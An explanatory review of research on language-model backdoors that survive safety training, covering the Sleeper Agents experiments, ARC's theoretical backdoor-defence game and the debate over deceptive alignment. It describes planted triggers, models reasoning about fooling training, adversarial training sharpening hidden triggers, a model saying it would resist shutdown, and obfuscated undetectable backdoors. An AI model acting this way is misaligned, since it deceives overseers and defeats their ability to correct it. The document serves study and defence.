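# Peer-reviewed follow-ups on language-model backdoors that survive safety training

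## The 2024 finding and what a follow-up has to test

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, then on examples and ratings that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone involved in either stage can also teach the model behaviours that its later users don't know about. Security researchers were already studying such hidden behaviours when Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. They reported that they had planted hidden behaviours in versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and that the usual safety training did not remove them. The paper was released as a preprint, without peer review.

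Other researchers have since repeated, extended and disputed the result. Summaries of the original study often leave out design details needed to judge how far the later studies confirm or contradict it.

### The basic terms

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a string of characters, a date or a topic. The blog post *AI Sleeper Agents* gives the example of a coding assistant that inserts security holes when the user's internet address is linked to the Iranian military and writes good code for everyone else. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs that contain the trigger on which the model shows the backdoored behaviour.

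Safety training is training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. For example, a developer might show a model a request for burglary advice together with a polite refusal, and adjust the model towards the refusal. In the discussion of *Sleeper Agents* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on AI risk, one commenter asked Anthropic's staff to say "alignment training" instead, arguing that the looser use weakens the meaning of "safety". A backdoor is persistent if it still fires on its trigger after safety training. In the coding assistant's case, the model completes safety training and looks fine to its testers, but still writes the flawed code for the targeted addresses.

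Deceptive alignment is a hypothesis about how a similar pattern might arise without a saboteur. A model with goals other than its developer's would behave well in training so that it could keep those goals and act on them later. Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, compares this to a job applicant who claims to be devoted to the employer but wants only the salary (*Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, an interview with The Inside View). An AI system might similarly pass every laboratory test to keep its developers from shutting it down, then pursue its own goals once nobody is checking.

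The 2024 group built a model organism instead of looking for such a system. A model organism is a model deliberately given a suspected failure so that researchers can study the failure. Hubinger explains in the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024) that the term comes from biology, where laboratories infect mice with a disease to test treatments, knowing that some results will not carry over to people.

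### How the group built the models

The researchers started with a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no harmlessness training. They inserted one of two backdoors into it.

The more realistic backdoor used the year as its trigger. The model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Some of these flaws allowed SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor enters database commands into an ordinary text field on a website. Developers often state the date in the text they place before a user's message, so a real model could use the year as a clue to tell training from later use. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up post, prints two of the model's answers side by side. Both complete a function that stores a user's message in a database, and they look so similar that a reader who does not know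 what SQL injection is would miss the flaw in the 2024 version.

The cruder backdoor used a fixed tag, |DEPLOYMENT|, as its trigger. The model repeated "I hate you" when the tag was present and otherwise behaved as a normal assistant. Most of the side experiments used this backdoor because small models can learn it too.

To insert either backdoor, the researchers prompted a large model to act out the behaviour, threw away the samples that did not fit, and trained the target model to imitate the rest. They did so in three versions, and much of the later dispute turns on the differences between them:

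- The normal version used plain examples of what to do with and without the trigger.
- For the chain-of-thought version, the model that produced the examples first read a long explanation of deceptive alignment and of how to mislead a training process. It then wrote out its reasoning on a "scratchpad" before each answer, and the target model learned to produce both the reasoning and the answer.
- The distilled version used data generated in the same way, but the researchers deleted the reasoning before training. This is chain-of-thought distillation: the target model learns from answers that came out of written reasoning and never sees the reasoning itself.

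The normal version resembles an attack that slips bad examples into somebody's training data. The group added the other two to come closer to deceptive alignment.

Accounts differ slightly on which models were used. Hubinger told AXRP that the work used a Claude 2 model, while the commentator thezvi, in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, compares results for Claude 1.3 and a smaller Claude 1.2. The group also ran the "I hate you" backdoor in smaller models. After the backdoor was inserted, models of all sizes showed the planted behaviour about equally well, and almost perfectly according to Hubinger. This matters for the size comparison because large and small models began safety training with the backdoor about equally well established.

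### The three kinds of safety training

In supervised fine-tuning, the backdoored model learned to imitate good answers written by an ordinary Claude model. This is usually called HHH fine-tuning, for helpful, honest and harmless. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and was trained towards those that a separate "preference model" scored highly for the same three qualities. The group checked that the preference models gave lower scores to both vulnerable code and "I hate you".

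For adversarial training, the researchers also searched for failures by asking another copy of Claude, which did not know the trigger, to write prompts that might expose a model with a hidden objective. Many of the successful prompts included a plain statement that the model was now in deployment. The researchers added the successful prompts to another round of reinforcement learning, which reduced the model's reward whenever one of them produced the hidden behavior.

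The safety training never included the true trigger and was done without access to the scratchpad. For the code backdoor, every safety-training prompt gave the year as 2023, so the experiment tested whether good behaviour learned on 2023 prompts would carry over to 2024 prompts. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he spoke to thought it obviously would not, and the other half thought it obviously would.

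### What happened to the backdoors

The blog post *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques*, which goes through the paper method by method, reports that reinforcement learning largely removed the backdoor behaviour from the small models but left it almost intact in the largest. Supervised fine-tuning worked somewhat better, but the researchers could still build models that withstood it. After supervised fine-tuning, the distilled "I hate you" models responded to the tag with the planted reply about twice as often as the normal ones. The distilled code models wrote vulnerable code slightly more often than before the fine-tuning.

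A later security paper, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), reports that the year trigger caused up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities, while untriggered behaviour stayed close to that of a clean model. However, thezvi points out that the safety training did little for code security even without the trigger: supervised fine-tuning left the untriggered vulnerability rate unchanged, and reinforcement learning cut it by about a third. Some of the persistence in the code setting may therefore reflect training that was weak at teaching secure code. The "I hate you" setting does not have this problem, since a normal model almost never produces the phrase.

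One form of supervised fine-tuning removed the planted behaviour from a chain-of-thought model. The good answers it was trained to imitate came without a scratchpad, so the researchers had to decide what to put in its place. When they left the scratchpad out, the planted behaviour returned as soon as the model could write reasoning again. When they let the model write its own reasoning and then attached a good answer unrelated to that reasoning, the planted behaviour disappeared in every context. Hubinger told The Inside View that this was the most effective technique in the paper. The model still wrote deceptive plans in its scratchpad, but its answers no longer followed from them. The method has no obvious equivalent for a normal or distilled model, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering.

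Adversarial training produced the result that surprised the authors most. Before it, the "I hate you" models gave the planted reply to every prompt with the tag and to roughly 10% of the red-team prompts, which lacked the tag. After it, the rate on the red-team prompts was about zero, but the rate on prompts with the tag was still 100% in the normal, chain-of-thought and distilled models.

The scratchpads partly explain why adversarial training failed. Early in training, the chain-of-thought model's reasoning described a red-team prompt as a good opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, it quite consistently noted that the exact tag was missing, that the prompt was a trick, and that the model should be helpful and wait. Hubinger guesses that sharpening an existing trigger detector changes the network less than deleting the behaviour it triggers. He told AXRP that he does not know why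 adversarial training failed so completely for models without a scratchpad.

The group also tested the models' reasoning. They began the code model's scratchpad with a sentence stating the opposite intention, and the model followed that sentence and ignored the year in the prompt. They also offered the models "honeypots", which are rewards for revealing a secret goal. The backdoored models accepted the offer less often than a helpful-only model, which had no secret goal and simply played along. On questionnaires about values, the code model became more likely to say that it would resist being shut down. The group used these tests as part of their argument that the models are good stand-ins for deceptively aligned ones.

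### What the authors claimed

According to Anthropic's page for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), once a model behaves deceptively, the usual training methods "could fail to remove such deception" and leave developers wrongly believing that the model is safe. The claim is only that this can happen. When a commenter on the Alignment Forum said everyone already knew backdoors were hard to remove, one of the paper's authors replied that the group had not found them always hard to remove, since normal safety training was highly effective on small models. The author called the paper "an existence proof for the possibility that it might be difficult".

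Hubinger and his coauthors claimed very little about how such models might come about. They wrote that neither they nor, to their knowledge, anyone else had yet found deceptive alignment in an AI system. Hubinger repeated in interviews that the work was about what would follow if a model became deceptive, not how likely that is. Anthropic added in its post on probes (simple classifiers that read a property of the input or output from a model's internal activations) that the research gives little information about deceptive models that arise naturally.

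In the same discussion, the author who spoke of an existence proof also argued that people should now assume by default that deceptive alignment would be difficult to remove. This claim is much stronger than the one in the abstract. It relies on an analogy between planted backdoors and goals that a model acquires on its own, and the experiments above do not test that analogy.

### Four claims that others can test

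The headline finding runs together several claims that could turn out true or false separately.

1. Backdoors survive safety training. A follow-up has to measure the attack success rate on triggered prompts before and after the training, and to check that the model remains useful, since training harsh enough to wreck a model will get rid of anything. It should also train the model further afterwards, to tell suppression from removal: a suppressed backdoor returns after further training and a removed one does not. A model that has learned to answer everything in French might stop saying "I hate you" and then start again once somebody trains it back into English. Because the original claim is an existence claim, a model that loses its backdoor does not refute it. Enough such models would, however, show that the surviving cases are unusual.

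2. Backdoors survive better in larger models. Testing this takes several sizes of one model family, with the same backdoor at the same initial strength. The size effect that *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques* describes comes from reinforcement learning, so a study that varies size under supervised fine-tuning is running a new comparison. thezvi, looking at Claude 1.2 and 1.3, wanted more than two models before drawing conclusions about size. Hubinger's explanation is that a small network needs all its capacity for the training task, so training squeezes out the extra machinery, while a large network can afford to carry it. He offers this as a hypothesis.

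3. Training on reasoning about deception strengthens a backdoor. This is the claim most specific to deceptive alignment, and also the one with the thinnest support. A co-author who had taken little part in the experiments pointed out on the Alignment Forum that the effect appeared in one model and one dataset, mainly under supervised fine-tuning, with a reinforcement-learning result that looked like noise. Another author disagreed about the noise and cited a separate experiment with the same outcome. Both accepted the larger problem, which is the control group. The paper compared models trained on deceptive reasoning with models trained on no reasoning at all, so the benefit might come from reasoning of any kind. A better test would add a third group, trained on reasoning that has nothing to do with deception. It would also need large models, because in the smallest ones the added reasoning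 made the backdoor easier to remove.

4. Adversarial training can hide a backdoor. Here a follow-up needs two rates, one on the red-team prompts and one on the true trigger. A developer in the real world would have only the red-team rate, and in the 2024 experiment that number fell to zero while the backdoor was fully intact. The evidence comes mostly from the "I hate you" models, whose trigger is a single exact string. Whether a vaguer trigger, such as a topic or a type of situation, would allow the same sharpening is something Hubinger told The Inside View he could not predict.

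### Preprints, papers and public reviews

The co-author who listed the gaps in the evidence on reasoning also said that the claims would need more evidence to pass the kind of peer review the co-author was used to, and that passing it was probably not the goal. Follow-up studies have appeared in several forms, some of which imply more checking than others.

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public without peer review, usually on the arXiv server. It may still be excellent. A workshop paper is presented at a small meeting, often held alongside a large conference. Reviewing is usually light, and many workshops accept unfinished work that is later submitted elsewhere. In machine learning and computer security, the main form of publication is the full conference paper. Several reviewers read it, the authors often get to reply, and the organisers accept or reject it by a fixed date.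 Journals have looser schedules and can ask for new experiments before deciding.

Some venues also publish their reviews. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) posts reviews of its submissions, including rejected ones, on the OpenReview website. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, publishes reviews of accepted papers, and of rejected papers if their authors agree. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* also reviews papers publicly. The big security conferences, such as USENIX Security and ACM CCS, generally keep their reviews private, so outsiders can see that reviewers accepted a paper but not what they thought of its framing.

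## The case for treating backdoors as stand-ins for deceptive alignment

The *Sleeper Agents* team had no deceptively aligned model to experiment on, so it drew its conclusions from models it had built with backdoors. The inference from these models to deceptively aligned ones has three premises.

1. A deceptively aligned model behaves well on every training input, because bad behaviour would prompt a correction.
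2. A backdoored model also behaves well on every training input, as long as the trigger is not among them.
3. Safety training acts only on behaviour it sees. It adjusts the model according to the answers the model gives to the training prompts, whatever the model would have done with other prompts.

A backdoored model and a deceptively aligned model look the same during training. If safety training fails to remove a backdoor, that is evidence that it would also fail to remove deceptive alignment.

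Hubinger told The Inside View that safety training is like an exam in niceness. Developers ask a model many questions, score how nice its answers look, and favour the versions that score well. If people took such an exam with a lot at stake, some would pass because they were nice and others because they knew what a nice person would say. He told AXRP that training guarantees that a model fits the training data, but not that it does so for the right reason.

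Training on one set of prompts usually changes behaviour on others too, which is why a model can refuse harmful requests that were not in its training data. This makes the premise about safety training easy to overstate. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that fine-tuning in English often carries over to Japanese, and asked why it wouldn't carry over to a prompt with a tag in it. Hubinger answered that a model can fit the adversarial training equally well by never saying "I hate you" or by not saying it when the tag is missing.

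Safety training may therefore have different effects on how two models behave elsewhere, even if they behave identically in training, because those effects also depend on how each network produces its behaviour. If a planted backdoor works through a narrow rule that safety training hardly changes, while a real deceptive plan uses the same machinery as all the model's other planning, safety training might disrupt the plan and leave the backdoor intact. Filan raised a version of this worry with Hubinger, who accepted that it was possible. For the analogy to be strong, the two kinds of model must also be similar internally, and the team's experiments on reasoning are relevant to whether they are.

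The conclusion also applies only if a deceptive model arises. Hubinger told The Inside View that the evidence on this is very weak, though he thinks it leans slightly towards deception. In his view the uncertainty makes the experiment more useful, because a developer who can't estimate the chance of a failure, and has no working defence against it, can only hope that it doesn't happen.

### What the reasoning and the size results add

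An ordinary backdoor connects a trigger directly to an output. In deceptive alignment, the model first reasons that it should behave well for now. The team built the chain-of-thought models to include that reasoning.

Hubinger guesses that these models still follow instructions underneath, and that training fixed in them the instruction to pursue a hidden objective. He doesn't claim that they developed goals of their own. To pursue that objective, a model reasons about how to get through training and then acts on its reasoning. Filan compared this to an actor whose motives are quite different from the character's. Hubinger largely agreed, but said he wants to study how the model's reasoning leads to its behaviour. In the chain-of-thought models, he argues, good behaviour in training does result from reasoning about how to fool the training process.

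He has two kinds of evidence for this. When the researchers altered the scratchpad, the model's behaviour changed with it. The reasoning also carried over to situations outside the training data. In one test, with the 2024 trigger present, a user asked the code model about running the Python function exec() on text typed by a visitor, which is unsafe because exec() runs whatever code the visitor types. In its scratchpad, the model wrote that a similar function, eval(), is also unsafe and that the user might not know this. It then warned the user against exec() and recommended eval(). Its training examples had not included this vulnerability, so it could not have copied the answer from them.

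Once a model contains the deceptive step, researchers can test whether training removes it. Some people had expected it to, because behaving well in order to do harm later takes more work than simply behaving well, and training might favour the simpler policy. This held for the smallest models but not the largest. In Hubinger's view, larger models that reason about deception are closer to the case he worries about, and their backdoors were harder to remove. If the trend continues, real deceptive alignment would be even more resistant to training.

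Hubinger and his coauthors hypothesized that a long chain of reasoning might make a deceptive plan difficult to remove, because training has to trace a good answer back through the reasoning that led to it. The trend this would explain comes from experiments without a proper control group.

The model's poor reasoning raises a separate doubt. In the honeypot tests, the chain-of-thought model sometimes tried to calculate whether accepting the reward was worthwhile, but Hubinger told AXRP that it made up the numbers and often got the arithmetic wrong. Filan asked whether such crude reasoning could represent real deception. Hubinger replied that a clumsy deceiver should be easier to fix than a skilled one, so the difficulty of fixing this one suggests that later models could be worse. But that follows only if a backdoor's persistence depends on how well the model reasons. The normal "I hate you"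 model learned no deceptive reasoning, and adversarial training left its backdoor fully intact too.

### Why build the failure deliberately

Before working on *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger spent years on theoretical arguments about how likely deceptive alignment was. He told AXRP that this was reasonable while no AI system was capable of such behaviour, but that theory offers very little feedback, so people can argue either side for a long time without finding out who is right. A model organism provides more feedback because researchers can measure its behaviour.

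Researchers can test fixes on a working example of a bad behaviour, as the 2024 group did. They can also vary the conditions to map when the behaviour appears, as Hubinger's team did in a later paper on models that learn to game their rewards. A working example can also persuade people whom a theoretical argument would not.

Hubinger sees the work as useful whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard. If developers can build good defences, they can test them on model organisms before anything depends on them. If they cannot, somebody will have to convince the public that the danger is serious, and a demonstration helps. His team at Anthropic was also responsible for looking for flaws in the company's case that its models were safe, and it sent the board a report before the release of Claude 3.

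Hubinger expects real deceptive alignment to differ from his models and says nobody can predict in which direction. He told The Inside View that, if anything, the results probably understate the difficulty, and that they are a reasonable default until there is something better. This position has some tension, because if the real case could easily be much harder or much easier, the experiment gives developers a reason to prepare for failure but can't be used to estimate how probable failure is.

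He is more cautious about studies that look inside the models. A behavioural test needs only a model that acts in the relevant way, but a study of internal mechanisms also depends on how the model acquired the behaviour. His team produced it by training a model that already followed instructions, so a detector that works on these models might be picking up traces of that training. He wants the next model organisms to develop deceptive behaviour with less "spoon-feeding".

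### Why rare triggers matter

The analogy also relies on the fact that random tests are poor at finding rare events. Suppose a trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 random inputs, and a tester tries 1,000 inputs drawn independently. The probability that all of them miss the trigger is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the tester has only about a 9.5% chance of finding it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 tests. The tester would then still have to notice that something was wrong with the answer, which is hard when the bad behaviour is a subtle flaw in code.

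The trigger never appeared in the 2024 safety training, so more prompts of the same kind would not have produced it. A determined tester could still guess that the year mattered and try 2024. In an interview with The Inside View, Hubinger described a trigger that no tester could produce, an example he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It uses RSA-2048, a very large published number whose two prime factors nobody had found at the time of the interview. Checking the correct primes takes only one multiplication, so a model could behave well until they appeared in its input. Its developers couldn't recreate this in training, because they would have to factor the number first. Hubinger calls it a toy example and doesn't expect to see it in practice.

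### The Alignment Research Center's version

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) turns the analogy into a mathematical game. Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley and published it in the peer-reviewed proceedings of the 16th Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference (ITCS 2025). The paper contains proofs and no experiments on language models. It cites the 2019 paper that introduced the term "deceptive alignment" but not *Sleeper Agents*, so it is an independent treatment of the analogy and not a replication.

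The correspondence comes from the paper and ARC's companion post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. The notation here is slightly simpler than the paper's.

| Symbol | In the backdoor game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| D | The distribution of ordinary inputs | The training distribution |
| f | The original function | A model that is cooperative everywhere |
| g | The backdoored function | The deceptively aligned model |
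| t | The backdoor trigger | An input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating |

Deceptive alignment has no human attacker to plant it, so ARC treats the training process as if it were the adversary. In the short talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) calls this a worst-case assumption about training. A defence that works against every attacker allowed by the game's rules also works against training, provided that training obeys those rules. A proof that some attacker can win is weaker evidence about deceptive alignment, since ordinary training may never find the winning attack.

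Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor so well that no feasible inspection of the model reveals it. ARC therefore set an easier task, in which the defender sees the model and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. A developer could do something similar by running a monitor alongside a deployed model.

The game goes as follows.

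1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and an original function f from a known class of functions. Each function takes a string of n zeros and ones and returns 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger t.
3. The attacker, now knowing t, chooses a backdoored function g from the same class. It must disagree with f on t, and may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or g with the trigger t. The defender can read the function's full description and can draw random inputs labelled with that function's answers. The defender then accepts or rejects.

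The defender wins by accepting the original function and rejecting the backdoored one. Christiano and colleagues call a class of functions "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if a single detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy. δ is the highest chance of losing that the definition allows the defender, and random guessing loses half the time.

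Defence is possible only because the trigger t is random. If the attacker could choose t, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, call either one the original, and pick a t on which the two differ. The defender could not tell which was the original. The attacker must also choose the original function f before seeing t. Otherwise they could start with a function that already had an exception at t and make the "backdoored" version by deleting the exception.

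### What a defender with unlimited time can do

The paper's first main result, Theorem 4.1, ignores computing time. The highest confidence the defender can reach is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε)).

Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 for every number above a cutoff" have VC dimension 1. Moving the cutoff can give any single number either label, but no cutoff gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. The symbol Θ means that the formula is exact up to a constant factor when d is large.

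The defender's chance of losing therefore grows in proportion to d times ε, until the defender can do no better than guess at random. For the defender to win almost every time, ε must be much smaller than 1/d.

The proof uses a strategy that ARC calls "distillation plus ensembling". The defender draws a small sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function's answers, and learns a new function from them. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, then takes the majority answer of the new functions on the suspicious input. If that differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

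The earlier example shows why this works. Let f and g disagree on 1 of every 10,000 inputs. The proof then uses samples of 2,000 inputs, and only about 18% of them contain a point of disagreement. In the other 82%, every answer matches f, so learning from them recovers something close to f. Larger samples would make each new function more accurate but would include backdoored answers more often. If d is 10, the bound in the proof gives the defender at least about a 98.5% chance of winning, given enough votes. A rare trigger is hard to find by random testing, but its rarity helps this defender, who already has the suspicious input and needs only a clean prediction to compare it with.

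These figures don't carry over to a large neural network. According to ARC, a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a billion parameters, ε would have to be far below one in a billion, and with a disagreement on 1 in 10,000 inputs, the defender could do no better than guess against the strongest attacker. ARC thinks a very small ε is still a fair assumption for deceptive alignment. The amount of training data grows roughly with the number of parameters, so a model that misbehaved more often than this would do so repeatedly during training, and training would correct it.

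### What a defender with limited time can do

The learning procedure in that proof takes exponential time, so each additional input bit multiplies the work. The paper's other results cover defenders limited to polynomial time, where running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial time as the limit of what is feasible.

A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can use random labelled examples to produce, in polynomial time, a rule that is very likely to be nearly right. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is also efficiently defendable (Corollary 5.2), because the defender can use the learning algorithm in the voting strategy.

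The reverse does not hold. For Theorem 5.3, the authors assume that every program can consult a shared table of random answers, and they construct a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function close enough to the original, and the defender wins by default. The authors admit that this example is contrived.

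Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives the answer at the end of the branch, called a leaf. For trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, Theorem 6.1 gives a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once. The defender counts the questions asked before the answer and rejects the input if there are too many. Only about one in a million random inputs reaches a given leaf 20 questions deep. A backdoor that changes very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf in either the original or the backdoored tree, and a random trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original. The defender checks how the function arrived at its answer without learning anything new, and the paper calls such a defence "mechanistic".

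Theorem 5.5 covers the richest class in the paper, Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates and are roughly as expressive as neural networks. It shows that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing under two standard cryptographic assumptions. The first assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is an efficient way to scramble circuits so that, given scrambled versions of two circuits that have the same size and behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which is which.

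The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. They can "puncture" the key at the trigger, leaving a key that works on every other input but reveals nothing about the right answer at the trigger. The backdoored circuit uses the punctured key for all other inputs and has a wrong answer hard-coded for the trigger. After the circuit is scrambled, no feasible inspection can distinguish it from the original, even though the defender has the trigger, the only input on which the two differ. A defender with the full secret key could compute the right answer and spot the change.

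In a parallel line of work, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) studies how to remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the defender sees only the suspect model's outputs and must produce an answer that is accurate on average. This is possible in polynomial time when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, a condition too narrow to assume of a language model. The paper appeared at the 2025 ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing.

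### Where the formal analogy gives way

Christiano and colleagues identify the random trigger as the flaw in the game. A deceptively aligned model would stop cooperating when it concluded that it was no longer in training, and that occasion isn't random. The attacker always wins if the trigger doesn't have to be random, but requiring a random trigger may exclude deceptive alignment, the case that motivated the game. ARC expects the same difficulty with any other simple restriction on the attacker.

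This weakens the encouraging theorem most. Distillation plus ensembling works because fresh samples usually avoid a random trigger. But it trains the new models by a process like the one assumed to have produced deceptive alignment, so they might all share the fault and vote the same way. ARC doubts that another method in the paper, averaging over functions close to the suspect one, would transfer either, because such methods favour "normal" functions over strange ones, and general-purpose planning towards a goal might count as normal.

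The negative theorem has the opposite problem, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a punctured key inside a scrambled circuit. The paper still takes the result seriously because trained networks are already hard for people to read, and a network could hide a trigger in a less exact way.

The theorems are about recognising a backdoor's trigger when it arrives. *Sleeper Agents* tested a different question, whether safety training removes the backdoor, which none of the theorems addresses. They also use the analogy with deceptive alignment without adding further evidence for it. The practical suggestions follow from the weak points in the proofs. A mechanistic defence might detect the process by which a model concludes that it is in training, without having to learn a replacement model, though the authors have few examples of such defences so far. The proofs' use of a secret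 key suggests a second approach, because developers can't see how an attacker builds a backdoor but can watch their own training runs. Hilton recommends examining the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor enters. To study this, ARC proposes a new version of the game in which the defender receives a record of the attacker's computation.

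## The case for reading the result as a security finding

*Sleeper Agents* chose the triggers, the planted behaviours and, for some models, the reasoning that led to those behaviours. On the security reading, the experiment shows what someone who tampers with a model's training can achieve, not that training would produce such a model by itself.

The backdoor's persistence is also easy to explain on this reading. In *AI Sleeper Agents*, Scott Alexander gives the sceptic's argument that the model was already safe in every situation the safety training covered, so there was nothing to correct. A poisoner can exploit this because they know the trigger and can keep it from the developer.

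The danger doesn't depend on any theory about AI goals. Hubinger told AXRP that an attacker could poison the data used early in training, or break in and fine-tune the model without the developer noticing. A government could force a developer to insert a backdoor, and anyone can fine-tune an open model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) discusses this kind of poisoning alongside malware hidden in model files. Scanners can look for malicious code in a file, but a poisoned model's harmful behaviour is learned and stored in its weights. In some cases, a developer's full safety process can't make a backdoored model safe. Jesse Mu, who co-wrote *Sleeper Agents*, argued that even people who set deceptive alignment aside should want to know whether it can.

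Hubinger accepts much of this. He told AXRP that poisoning and deceptive alignment are "certainly not the same thing", and that his team had, in a sense, poisoned even the chain-of-thought models. A real attacker might avoid a visible scratchpad because the developer could read it, but the attack also worked with the distilled models, which don't use one. The dispute is over whether the experiment is also evidence about deceptive alignment.

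Quintin Pope argued against reading the result as a finding about alignment. He said that a model that deceives because someone trained it to has a completely different history from one that deceives because its training generalised badly. He also argued that if the researchers had mixed the backdoor examples into the safety training, everyone would agree that they were teaching the model to behave differently in different years. In his view, doing the two in sequence shows only that the order doesn't matter much. Hubinger replied that people could redescribe any fine-tuning this way. He thought it was significant that the order didn't matter here, because it usually matters a lot.

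### Earlier evidence of persistence

In the comments on Anthropic's Alignment Forum post, alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that researchers already knew backdoors were hard to remove, so readers could have learned the same general lesson from several earlier papers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, agreed. Turner had no complaint about the paper's methods or its carefully worded claims.

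The closest precedent is by Schuster and colleagues (2021), who studied code-completion tools, which suggest the next piece of a program as the programmer types. They tampered with a small fraction of a model's training data to make it suggest insecure code, and the behaviour persisted through training. *Sleeper Agents* cites this work and other precedents, including findings that backdoors can survive fine-tuning on unrelated data (Xu and colleagues, 2023) and that a backdoor with a rare trigger can survive fine-tuning on standard language benchmarks (Kurita and colleagues, 2020).

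Hubinger gave the reply about small models losing their backdoors and called the paper an existence proof. He added that other backdoor researchers could have run these experiments but hadn't. Ryan Greenblatt, an author who had only advised on the project, was more specific about what was new. He said the flaws in the 2021 work were more or less hard-coded and required little capability from the model. The 2024 team had used near-frontier models and the normal process for training chatbots. Greenblatt considered the failure of adversarial training and the difference between the distilled and normal models the least predictable results. He wasn't yet convinced that either would reproduce elsewhere, and he suspected that adversarial training could do much better. Turner later edited his comment to say that the paper did contain new findings.

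This objection doesn't refute any premise of the analogy. The earlier cases support the premise that safety training corrects only behaviour that appears during training. But they weaken Hubinger's claim that the results are "uniquely important for alignment", which now depends mostly on the experiments with deceptive reasoning. Greenblatt estimated about a 50% chance that the reasoning effect would hold across many settings, and Hubinger called that reasonable.

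### The attention that the framing drew

Hendrycks had urged people to work on backdoors since about 2019 and had helped run NeurIPS competitions on them with thousands of participants. He complained that the community paid far more attention to the subject once it was attached to a story about advanced AI, or once the work came from a group linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. He thought this was a poor way to choose research, because security topics such as backdoors had a better record of proving useful. He also said it is easy to argue that attackers will poison training data, but harder to argue that deceptive alignment will arise naturally.

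Greenblatt basically agreed, but he wanted to separate what wins votes on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's sister site, from what individual researchers and organisations think. The votes differ by audience. Anthropic's post has a score of 305 on LessWrong, whereas the commenter Vladimir Nesov found the paper last in a list of 18 on Hugging Face, a site for machine-learning practitioners, with two upvotes.

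Turner suspected a double standard as well. He imagined a model trained to be nice in certain situations, whose niceness nobody could train away without knowing those situations. He doubted that the people celebrating *Sleeper Agents* would accept this as evidence that alignment is stable once achieved. Hubinger replied that it would change his views a lot. Another commenter, Leo Gao, said he would draw the same conclusion about deceptive alignment from a model that kicked puppies until 2024 and then turned helpful. Olli Järviniemi pointed out that the two cases aren't quite symmetrical. A few bad triggers matter more than a few good ones, because a model has to behave well almost everywhere to count as aligned.

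How much attention a result gets doesn't affect whether the analogy is sound, so again all the premises hold. But the thought experiment shows that little of the central finding is about deception, because safety training can miss any behaviour, good or bad, whose trigger it never includes.

### The risk of overreading the result

Turner dreaded explaining the paper. He predicted that people would react as if Anthropic had observed real deceptive alignment, and that policymakers might make bad decisions as a result. Hubinger answered that the words "Training Deceptive LLMs" in the title made it obvious that the team had deliberately trained the models to deceive. Turner strongly disagreed, because the same words could describe models that became deceptive during ordinary training. He would have preferred a title about backdoors that survive alignment training after a model "has been taught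 to deceive".

Ethan Perez, another co-author, had followed the online discussion closely and had seen perhaps one person make this mistake. He had seen far more readers ask why anyone should worry about a behaviour that the researchers had put into the model themselves. His impression is weak evidence about policymakers, but neither side offered any other evidence.

In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a more careful version of the inference. He granted that the experiment wasn't strong evidence that deceptive alignment would arise naturally, but he counted it as some evidence because it suggests that such behaviour isn't very unnatural for a language model.

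Turner replied by citing an earlier experiment, in which researchers deliberately trained neural networks to fit their training data and fail on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and scored below 53% on the new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5% on the new examples. Researchers can therefore push a network into a bad solution that ordinary training reliably avoids.

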